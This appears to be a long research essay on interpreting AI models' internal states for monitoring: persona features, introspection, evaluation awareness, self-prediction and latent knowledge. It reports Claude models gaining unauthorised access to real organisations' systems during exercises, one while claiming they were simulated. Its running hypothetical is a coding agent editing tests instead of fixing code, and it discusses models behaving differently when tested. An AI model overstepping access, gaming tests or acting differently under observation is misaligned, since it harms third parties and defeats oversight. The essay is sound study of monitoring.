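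Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared a model's features before and after training that causes emergent misalignment. They found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the misalignment more strongly than any other and could predict whether a model would show it. According to Marks and colleagues, the feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the original training text. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's good behaviour, which is easier to explain if the earlier training had selected a different character, rather than building new mechanisms.

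The result closest to a self-model is the Assistant Axis, a direction in activation space that Lu and colleagues identified in 2025 and that appears to encode a model's identity as an AI assistant. Pushing activations away from the assistant end seems to make a model lose this identity, and emotional conversations can cause a similar drift. The axis already exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. According to the abstract on the website of MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment research, post-training ties a model only loosely to the assistant end, and keeping activations within a fixed range along the axis makes the model's behaviour more stable.

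All this fits the persona selection model well, though Marks and colleagues warn of a bias in the evidence. Patterns that come from human text may be easier to interpret than patterns a network learns later, so researchers may mostly find the ones from human text.

Some observations don't fit the strictest version. In one experiment, the user's message asked for help with a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and a plan to poison a city's water if it landed tails, then broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the model it was built from typically put both near 50%. Because the model was completing the user's message, these preferences affected text outside the assistant's part. This could be because an underlying agent shares the assistant's preferences or, in line with the persona selection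 model, because the assistant's traits affect everything the network writes.

Outside the dialogue format, models after post-training usually behave much like ordinary text predictors. Given a request for a poem about cats without that format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against a strong agent behind the assistant. It is evidence against an agent that pursues its aims whenever it can, but an agent whose aims gave it no reason to change the file would write the same thing.

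Even if all the agency belongs to the character, a persona vector is part of a self-model only if something in the model links the trait to the assistant rather than to someone else in the text. The vector for evil can be active because the assistant is behaving badly or because it is writing a villain's lines for a novelist. Researchers could have the assistant quote a villain and condemn him in the same reply, then check whether any internal pattern indicates whose trait it is. If none does, a monitor based on the vector would also flag fiction.

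### Injecting a concept

Conversation alone can't show whether a model has access to its own states, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore put a known state into the network and checked whether the model could report it. The main experiment on Claude models had four steps:

1. Choose a word, such as "bread", and record the activations at one layer when the user asks the model to talk about it. Subtract the average for other words. The result is a vector $v$ for the concept.
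2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. On some trials, replace the activations $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$ while the model reads the question and answers. On the others, change nothing.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions the concept, and then names the concept correctly.

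The order in the last step matters because strong injections make a model talk about bread anyway, and it could then infer from its own words that something had happened. A model that detects the injection before it mentions bread can't have relied on that inference.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. With injections in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept before recognising an injected thought, or without recognising one at all. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". The released models made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection.

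In such reports, a yes would be much more informative than a no. If the chance of an injection was 50% beforehand, and we treat every trial without a success as a no, then a no lowers that chance only to 44%. The conditions were also favourable, because the prompt had explained the experiment. When Lindsey simply asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 responses to injections suggested introspection.

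Several controls make simpler explanations less likely. The same injections didn't make the model answer yes to unrelated questions, so they hadn't just made it more agreeable. Random vectors worked less well and had to be larger to work at all. Models trained only to predict text detected injected thoughts no more often than they claimed to detect ones that weren't there, so post-training seems to matter. Versions of Claude given different post-training to minimise refusals also sometimes claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected.

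In another experiment, Lindsey forced an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When he injected the word's concept into the activations before the forced word, the model tended to say it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the forced word didn't have this effect. The model therefore seems to use a record of what it was about to say, which researchers can falsify.

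This experiment worked best just over halfway through the network, and the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect. Lindsey concludes that different kinds of introspection probably use different mechanisms. If so, the category "knows its own state" covers several mechanisms, and a monitor would need a separate entry for each kind of state the model can report.

### What the input can explain

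Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that some of the evidence for introspection doesn't require access to internal states. Their clearest case is a biofeedback-like experiment in which Ji-An and co-authors showed a model sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then asked it to label new ones. The sentences included "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and a version with "hated" instead of "loved". If the labels mostly separate good actions from bad ones, a model can learn them from the sentences alone.

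Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the good and bad labels before training the probe that produced the targets. The new targets still came from a real direction in the activations, but they were no longer related to the sentences' meaning. The models' accuracy fell close to that of always giving the most common label.

They also checked a study in which models predicted how strongly they held a belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. For one measure in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a simple classifier using only the words "France" and "Rome" got 57% right, compared with 48% for the model itself.

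The shuffled labels are a severe test. People can often tell when they are tired, but they can't report the activity of an arbitrary set of their neurons. A model might similarly have access to a few useful states and fail on a direction that is of no use to the network or to people. The classifier given only two names is better evidence, because it shows that the original task could be solved without introspection.

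Concept injection avoids this objection because the text is the same with and without an injection, so any difference in the answers must come from the activations. Singh and colleagues accept this, but object that the model may have a general sense that something is odd. They added a condition in which the prompt said things like "You are obsessed with X" and the activations were left unchanged. When the only options were an injected thought and no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B often reported an injected thought. When the models could also choose "textual manipulation", Llama performed near chance and favoured the injected thought, while Gemma mostly reported no intervention.

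They couldn't run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey had used, so those models might still pass. Passing the test also requires more than detecting an unusual state. A prompt about an obsession changes the activations too, and a model could correctly notice the change but be wrong about its cause. Noticing the change might be enough for a monitor that only needs to know that a state is unusual, but not for one that needs to tell whether an attacker altered the network or just wrote a strange prompt.

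Singh and colleagues also argue that introspection, in a strong sense, requires one process that takes another as its object. Dependence on activations is not enough, because everything a language model does depends on its activations, including judging whether a film review is positive. The two processes should be able to fail separately, for example when a model answers correctly but has badly misplaced confidence in the answer. Lindsey set a similar condition, that the model must represent the fact that it has a thought, and acknowledged that his evidence for this was only indirect.

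Better behavioural tests can't settle this, because the question is how the network produces its answer. Singh and colleagues describe 2026 work by Macar and colleagues, who found a distributed circuit in Gemma 3 27B that detects anomalies. Adding one general-purpose vector raised the rate of detection reports by about 75% for new concepts but left the underlying computation largely intact. So even when a network detects a change, a separate threshold seems to determine whether it reports the change.

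### Asking a model how it is

Asking the model for a number would be an easier way to fill in the self-model field. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested this on eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, and checked that steering along each probe changed how the models wrote. Each model then had 100 conversations of ten turns. At every turn, they separately asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9, and compared the rating with the probe's reading before and after the question.

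The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question. Where there was a clear positive relation, the probe reading from before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, while the reading from after it explained 13.6%. As the conversations went on, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe readings fell.

A question about feelings changed the state, typically by about three standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last reply changed it just as much. Readings of the state at the start of consecutive replies normally had a correlation of about 0.50, but the correlation fell to 0.12 when a question about feelings replaced the next message. A rating may therefore describe a state that the question produced.

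The ratings weren't specific either. A rating agreed best with its own probe in 9 of 32 cases, and with four probes we would expect 8 by chance, though a finer comparison found some preference for the right probe. The ratings also changed little when the question was about the user instead of the model. "How I am" looks like a merged category for these models, combining the user's mood and several of the model's own states in one answer.

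Steering along a probe usually moved the matching rating in the expected direction, so the ratings weren't arbitrary. Larger models did not do better, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters, and the most capable models Lindsey tested were generally the best at introspection. Monitoring activations without questioning the model avoids disturbing the state, but researchers still have to show that the state belongs to the model.

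### Knowing that it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than in real use. It matters for safety because a model that behaves well only in tests would pass all of them. The term groups at least three things as a single property of the self-model: detecting a test internally, stating in its output that it is being tested, and behaving differently during the test.

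Suppose a company gives the coding agent a made-up project to see whether it cheats. The agent might represent the project as artificial without saying so. It might write "this looks like a test" because such remarks are common in the text it learned from. Or it might detect the test, say so, and fix the function the same way it would for a customer.

Related experiments suggest that a model can detect something without reporting it. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about aquariums, and found the concept in their activations as they wrote. In some models, including Opus 4.1, the concept had faded to its normal level by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on the text. The vector that Macar and colleagues found changes reporting with little change to detection. Neither result is about tests, but both show that a model not mentioning something is poor evidence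 that it hasn't detected it.

In a study described by Marks and colleagues, Hua and colleagues trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Type hints have no inherent connection to evaluations, so training seems able to attach almost any behaviour to detecting one. A second model could detect evaluations equally well without adding type hints.

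*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) aims to separate and steer the components of a model's awareness of its own thinking. It builds on work that probes and controls models' awareness of being tested. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues published a probing study, and Abdelnabi and Salem reported that linear control of test awareness revealed differences in how far reasoning models complied with requests. This suggests that detecting a test and acting on it are connected in those models, so the three parts of evaluation awareness are probably only partly independent. But steering doesn't establish how they are connected, because a direction can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to its label, as parasite features do.

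Researchers could measure the overlap by weakening the pattern for "this is a test" and recording both what the agent says and which file it edits. If one variable controls both, they should change together. If the agent stops mentioning a test but still edits the same file, the pattern affects only what it says.

The probe also has to distinguish "this is a test" from "I am being tested". Benchmark questions often have a recognisable style, and a network might represent that style in the same way when it reads another model's test. Researchers could check for this by giving the agent a transcript of another model's evaluation to summarise. A pattern that is equally active when the agent summarises the transcript and when it is being tested itself represents a kind of text, so it doesn't belong in the self-model field.

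### Concepts that depend on the thinker

There is an argument that we should expect human categories to fit self-models worst. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he expects an AI's ontology to have some noticeable agreement with ours about the natural world, including electrons, and less agreement about actions and what they make possible. He expects "much larger differences" as the ontology "takes on any reflective aspects", meaning parts that mix with facts about the AI's own internals.

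Yudkowsky calls a concept reflective if its boundary depends on the mind that uses it. "Easy to understand" is reflective, unlike "apple", because easiness isn't in the environment. He thinks an AI may have nothing like our sense of effort, and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. But he allows that "easy to understand" may be general enough for a translation to exist.

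About a year and a half later, Wentworth replied that of course an AI wouldn't use the concept "easy for a human to understand" internally the way people do. He thinks an AI may still need the concept to predict people. Researchers could then find it in the network and wrongly assume it describes how the network deals with its own problems.

Research on personas gives a reason to expect closer agreement, at least for current models. If the network runs the assistant as a human-like character, it will apply human reflective concepts to the assistant, including ones that don't fit. For example, Claude referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology" when answering why people crave sugar. But this agreement is about the character, while Yudkowsky's prediction is about how a system represents its own workings. A network could describe a tired programmer convincingly without representing its own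 remaining capacity as tiredness.

One detail in the survey by Marks and colleagues fits his prediction better. Most features of a post-trained model were already present before post-training, and in one study under 1% were new. The new ones often relate to refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Several of these subjects concern the model itself or its situation, which is suggestive. But the new features might only add detail to a human-like character, and a network learns most about the situations that post-training covers.

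The poor results for introspection support the prediction less than they seem to. A model that detects only 20% of injected thoughts may have familiar concepts but poor access to its own states, just as people often explain their own behaviour wrongly in ordinary words. A direct test would have to compare all three kinds of concept in the same network, with equally good labels for each. Reflective concepts are the hardest to label because, while people can agree on which objects are apples, nobody has an independent way to identify when a network finds something easy.

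## Counterfactual responses as a category

According to the third field in the monitor's report, the coding agent would have repaired the function if the test file had been read-only. A network could hold goals and a self-model in its activations during a session, but a counterfactual response is a disposition. It depends on the network's weights and need not be recorded anywhere in its current activity.

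Suppose a toy agent has a unit $r$, which is 1 if the test file is read-only and 0 otherwise, and scores the option of repairing the function as

$$s = wr - 1$$

The agent repairs the function if $s$ is positive and otherwise tries to change the test. One agent has $w = 3$ and another has $w = -2$. In the actual session the file is writable, so both agents have $r = 0$ and $s = -1$, and no probe on their activations could distinguish them. If the file had been read-only, the first agent would have had $s = 2$ and repaired the function, while the second would have had $s = -3$ and looked for a way around the restriction. Someone who could read the agents' weights could predict this difference, but nobody can read a large model's dispositions from its weights in this way.

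Before it edits the test, a real agent might also suppose that the file is read-only and conclude that it would then have to repair the function. The agent's activations would then contain a forecast of its own behaviour that the monitor could read, but the forecast could be wrong.

So the field could refer to three things. The agent has the disposition if it would repair the function. It represents the disposition if some internal pattern stands for "I would repair it" and affects what it does. It can report the disposition if it answers correctly when someone asks. People can have any of these without the others. Someone may panic in lifts without knowing it, or know it and deny it, or tell everyone she is afraid of lifts and then find, the first time she takes one, that she isn't.

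### Three ways to fill the field

Researchers could rerun the agent from just before the edit with the test file made read-only. They could leave the text alone and swap in the activation pattern for "this file is read-only" from another session. Or they could ask for a prediction, either from the agent or from a second model trained to forecast its behaviour from its activations. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the answer is a rate rather than a yes or no. Here are some invented results, each out of 100:

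| Method | Repairs the function | Changes or bypasses the test | Stops and reports the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with a read-only file | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Swap the activation pattern | 35 | 60 | 5 |
| Ask the agent | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| Trained reader's forecast | 70 | 20 | 10 |

The intervention might give a lower figure than the reruns because the prompt still describes the file as writable, and the agent can recover that fact from a layer or position the researchers didn't change. This method is reliable only if the pattern captures the whole condition and nothing else, and if the network can process the altered activations normally. Asking the agent is reliable only if it can predict what it would do and answers honestly. Its answer of 96 could simply be what a careful programmer would say. The trained reader is reliable only if this session resembles the ones it was trained on, and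 its training labels would have to come from reruns.

Reruns are the most direct method because they test the model itself under the changed condition. With 100 reruns, the standard error on a rate of 60% is only about five percentage points. A larger concern is that the new prompt may change more than the researchers intended. Suppose the agent repairs the function in 85 of 100 runs when an administrator's note explains that the tests are protected, in 60 when it gets only a permission error, and in 30 when the error mentions a faulty disk. The file is read-only in all three cases, but the agent also learns from the note that somebody cares about the tests. The question of what the agent would do "if the file were read-only" then has no single answer, and the researchers should report which version they tried.

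### Asking a model to predict itself

If models could accurately report how they would respond, asking them would take much less computation than 100 reruns. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether an answer would favour the short-term or the long-term option. They also trained other models to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. Models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks.

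Models without this training did worse on some tasks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes work by Laine and colleagues, who found that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 could predict their own outputs to some extent. But when two decision rules applied equally well, every model they tested was barely better than chance at predicting which one it would use.

The 2024 result also has explanations that don't involve looking inward. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training data or learning tendencies, which alone could make one worse at predicting the other. According to Singh and colleagues, Binder and colleagues themselves note that a model may simulate its own processing of the imagined prompt, work out roughly what it would answer, and report a property of that answer.

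Simulation would still be useful to a monitor, but a correct answer would then come from a quick internal rerun rather than a stored fact about the model, as we should expect if the disposition is in the weights. Simulation would work best for short answers. A coding session can take hundreds of steps, many of which depend on what the agent finds in files it hasn't opened yet. Some tasks in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reflect this difference. One asks a model to predict the first, second or third word of its answer, while another asks it to predict the verdict it would reach on an ethical dilemma after step-by-step reasoning, without doing the reasoning.

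In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a larger test of whether models can predict their own tendencies. They measured twelve model set-ups from six companies on nine evaluations, then compared the measured rates with predictions. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer in each exam subject when the user pushed back. A good predictor would identify the subjects in which the model gives way most. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give way in any subject.

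| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
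| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Replacing "you" with "AI agents in general" made the predictions no worse. A model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them, but little knowledge of which tendencies are their own.

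This would be unsurprising if all the models behaved alike, so the researchers estimated how much there was to know. If $r$ is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, the share specific to the model is about

$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

For example, with $r = 0.6$ and $c = 0.9$, the share would be 56%. The actual share was about 4% for a test of which exam subjects a model finds hard, and reached 97% for following policies as an agent. Models therefore had individual tendencies to report, at least in agentic work. However, the models saw only the opening situation in the agentic tests, so their poor predictions may partly reflect how hard it is to forecast a long interaction.

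The one clear effect of asking models about "you" was that they predicted a rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller models, although a small improvement could have gone undetected. The results don't rule out self-knowledge altogether, because predictions based on the exact questions added a little information beyond the other models' behaviour, mainly in the evaluations of sycophancy and demographic bias.

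Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some of its predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it behaved before training. Blandfort and Pawar suggest why the gains were narrow. A network has to compute its response to a prompt when it processes that prompt, so training can attach a report to that computation, whereas a rate across many situations exists only in the weights and doesn't appear in any single run. They didn't test this interpretation inside the networks, but it fits the difference between their findings and those of 2024.

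They also generated new scenarios from the descriptions of the original ones and measured the models again. The new rates had an average correlation of only 0.14 with the originals, although the correlation reached 0.56 for one set of agentic scenarios. This suggests that a rerun is good evidence about the condition it recreates but can be poor evidence about another condition that has a similar description.

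Researchers can combine asking a model with rerunning it by letting the model run a copy of itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in other circumstances, and describes letting them call a fresh copy of themselves to find out. The coding agent could similarly start a copy in a project with a read-only test file and report what the copy did, so its answer might be right without any self-knowledge.

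### Explanations as predictions

When a model explains why it did something, the explanation also implies how it would have responded to some other inputs. If a coding agent explains that it changed 31 to 30 because the project's documentation required 30, it shouldn't make the change when the documentation requires 31. We can test the explanation by showing it to people along with an altered input, asking them to predict what the agent will do, and running the agent on that input to check their predictions.

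The test needs a comparison group that sees no explanation. If both groups predict 60% of the reruns correctly, the explanation hasn't helped people predict how the agent behaves. If people who see the explanation get only 45%, it has misled them, even if it sounded reasonable.

Some evidence suggests that models' explanations would often fail to predict how they would answer if the prompt were changed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning usually didn't acknowledge this. Someone who relied on that reasoning would expect the same answer without the hint, and would often be wrong. People have the same weakness. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons that hadn't caused their choices.

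### Whether Claude believed it was in a simulation

The most detailed attempt so far to check a model's explanation against its counterfactual behaviour followed a security failure. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during exercises to find a hidden piece of information belonging to a fictional company. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The post explained that Claude believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and it treated the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

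In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading. It had inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote about its surroundings, and it now thought such evidence couldn't support so strong a claim. For the new assessment, researchers also paused transcripts at many points to ask the model questions, applied interpretability tools to its activations, and edited transcripts and reran the model from the edited point.

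The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated while it took harmful actions. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the signs of a real system, but during the incident it clearly treated evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

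The researchers then made it clearer that the systems were real, just before the model committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which it acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. The model's stated confidence that it was in a simulation was therefore a poor explanation for its behaviour.

Whether the systems were real may still have affected the model's decision. Suppose it goes ahead unless its confidence that they are real is at least 95%. Raising that confidence from 10% to 70% would then change what it writes but not what it does. Consistent with this, when the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live and not a replica, the model abandoned its original route every time, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. But the line may also have acted as a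 warning from whoever runs the exercise, in which case it changed more than the model's estimate of whether the host was real.

The model's answers to questions were no more stable. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of cases normally and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time. Interpretability tools gave weak signs of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic considered inconclusive on their own.

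Two other models gave reasons that fitted their behaviour better:

| Model | Reason it gave | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The systems were simulated | Added signs that they were real | Went ahead about as often as before |
| Opus 4.7 | The real company was part of the exercise | Added a notice that access wasn't permitted | Engaged the target in 23% of reruns instead of 69% |
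| An internal research model | The systems were simulated | Wrote into its reasoning that they were real | Backed off in 100% of reruns instead of 5.5% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, as expected, since the model already described the company as real. The notice about permission had a much larger effect. But the model may not have had much of a belief that it was authorised, because when the researchers asked who had authorised it to access a real company's system, it answered every time that nobody had.

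For the internal research model, the answer can depend heavily on what "if it were real" means. Asked whether it would carry on if it knew for certain that its target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 cases, but in 210 of those it continued with its task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. This isn't strictly a contradiction, since it denied that the condition applied. When the researchers inserted a statement that the target was real into its reasoning, it always backed off, compared with 14% of the time for a neutral statement in the same place. When it had to infer that the target was real from a real company's name, it backed off in 5.5% of reruns. So it seems true that this model would stop if it accepted that the target was real, but mostly false that it would stop if the target were real, and the second claim matters more for safety.

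This model had in fact stopped in the original incident, and in July Anthropic took that as an encouraging sign. The reruns suggest that it may have been luck. Each rerun covered up to ten actions, so if successive stretches were independent, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^{10} \approx 0.43$$

If they weren't independent, the model might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely. Either way, a single run is weak evidence about a disposition.

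Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing a task, and it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The assessment is Anthropic's study of its own models, and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate the incidents. But the numbers already show that a single entry such as "believes it is in a simulation" would have been a poor summary of Mythos 5. The entry fits what the model wrote, but it doesn't predict what the model did when the evidence changed. It also leaves out that the model could recognise the same evidence as real in another context.

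### A test for the other fields

Counterfactual responses seem more useful for checking the rest of a monitor's report than as something to read from activations. If the coding agent's goal is to get the test to pass, it should look for another way to make it pass when the file is read-only, and it should stop when someone else has already repaired the function. If it believes it has permission to edit the file, evidence that it lacks permission should change its behaviour. There is little reason to include an entry in the report if it predicts what the agent does in reruns under these changed conditions no better than a rival entry, even if a probe can decode it.

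In one of the incidents, the internal research model kept working after its intended target shut down. This could reflect either a fixed goal of attacking outside systems or a goal of completing the assigned task unless there was an accepted way to quit. When the researchers changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment failed, it gave up in every rerun within four turns of discovering the failure, as the second goal predicts but the first does not.

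Contingency plans are an exception. When the agent has already decided to repair the function if the edit fails, that decision may be active in the current session, and a monitor could report it as a fallback plan. The monitor's report should still present it as a plan, not as a fact about what the agent would have done.

Reruns are too slow to do before every edit, so a live monitor might use a trained reader's forecasts and check a sample of them later. A harder problem is that researchers can't safely recreate some of the conditions that matter most. When Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The tests therefore can't establish what the models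 would do on real systems, because the tests are only safe to run on simulated ones.

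## Translating internal states into words

People chose the three fields in the monitor's report on the coding agent. A more flexible monitor could pass the agent's activations to a second model, which would answer questions about them or describe them in ordinary language. People would no longer have to decide in advance what to look for. But they would still have to train the second model, and it is hard to reward a model for reporting the information in the activations rather than what people would believe.

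### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* explains this problem with a building called the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. An AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture, so the video would still look good. The AI must have some information about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera would show.

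An obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two reporters that could result: a direct translator, which converts the predictor's representation of the diamond into human terms, and a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video.

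| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A skilled thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

Nobody can label cases like the one in the last row with confidence, so the training data contains only cases like those in the other two rows, where both reporters give the same answers. If people do label some skilful thefts, they will write "yes" by mistake, and the human simulator will get the better score. Extra cameras would help for a while, but a stronger AI might find plans that fool people despite them.

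The difficulty of translation depends on how the predictor represents the world. If it had a variable for whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the translator would only need to copy it. In one of the paper's examples, the predictor instead records what is at every point in space, and the translator can still use a short rule: check each point until it finds the diamond. But if the predictor's variables correspond to neither objects nor places, the translator needs a complicated rule for what counts as a diamond, and more rules for pedestals, thieves and everything else people might ask about. The human simulator needs none of these rules because it works from the predicted video, which the predictor has to produce anyway. It does need a model of how people interpret videos, but the size of that model doesn't depend on which variables the predictor uses.

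In an invented example, the simulator might take 10,000 instructions for any predictor, while the translator takes 100 if the predictor represents objects and a million if it doesn't. Training tends to find simple solutions, so a large ontology mismatch makes the simulator more likely. It isn't obvious which is simpler for today's language models. They have learned our concepts from human text, which should make translation simple, but they have also learned how people judge what they see, which makes simulation simple too.

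Even a perfect direct translator would lose some information. If people had no concept of bacteria, it could report that Alice is ill, but not why. We could ask instead about consequences we can understand, since events we can't understand arguably matter to us only through those. This seems to work as long as the model has computed the consequences. If it represents the bacteria but hasn't computed their effect on Alice, there is no answer to translate.

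The same ambiguity would affect a reader for the coding agent. Suppose reviewers label several thousand sessions as honest or dishonest, and developers train the reader on these labels. It might learn to detect the agent's reasons or to predict what a reviewer would write after seeing the transcript. Either kind of reader would flag the change from 31 to 30, but their results would differ when the agent hides a similar change in a 4,000-line edit, which is when people most need the reader.

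### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) learn to describe activations in words without labels for what the activations mean. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds them from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short passages about it. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and produces a vector from the passages. Training rewards the verbaliser when this vector is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring the two vectors closer.

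The usual score is the fraction of variance explained. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ the average activation, then

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

For example, if always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the rebuilt vectors have an error of 0.15, the score is 0.70. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

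This objective doesn't require the passages to be readable, and in early experiments some runs produced garbled text even as their scores rose. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on pairs of activations and summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries by reading pieces of text and describing what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each. This warm start alone typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to its starting style. An NLA therefore begins by imitating what an observer would guess from the text, which is uncomfortably close to a human simulator, and only the later training depends on how well the passages identify the activation.

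The results are still impressive. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's passages mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore looked for training examples with a translated prompt and an untranslated answer, and found some. They probably wouldn't have thought to ask a question that revealed this.

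Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden objective. AI agents using an NLA could find the root cause of the model's behaviour without searching its training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed. The agents could also talk to the model, so they weren't relying on activations alone. The NLA's explanations varied with the layer it was trained on. Explanations from two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned the model's specific biases but not the reward models it was trained to satisfy, while those from just before the midpoint mentioned both.

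To look for evaluation awareness, the researchers sampled 50 places in each response and flagged the transcript if any of the descriptions referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output. They also flagged 4% of transcripts from real coding sessions. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the number flagged. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a representation of how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same results, so these checks don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

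Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, came closer to testing latent knowledge. They asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it saw NLA descriptions of four to eight activations than when it saw the text itself. It therefore seems to carry information that it can't use when asked directly. Part of the gain may come from the verbaliser's extra training, which could have made it better than the original model at drawing conclusions from the same information.

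NLAs often produce false claims. Given an activation from a passage on Korean historical records, an NLA might name a king the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than specific ones, and that a claim was more reliable when it recurred at neighbouring words. They recommend reading for themes, which is sensible, but a theme such as "editing a test" may not show whether the model is cheating or doing maintenance.

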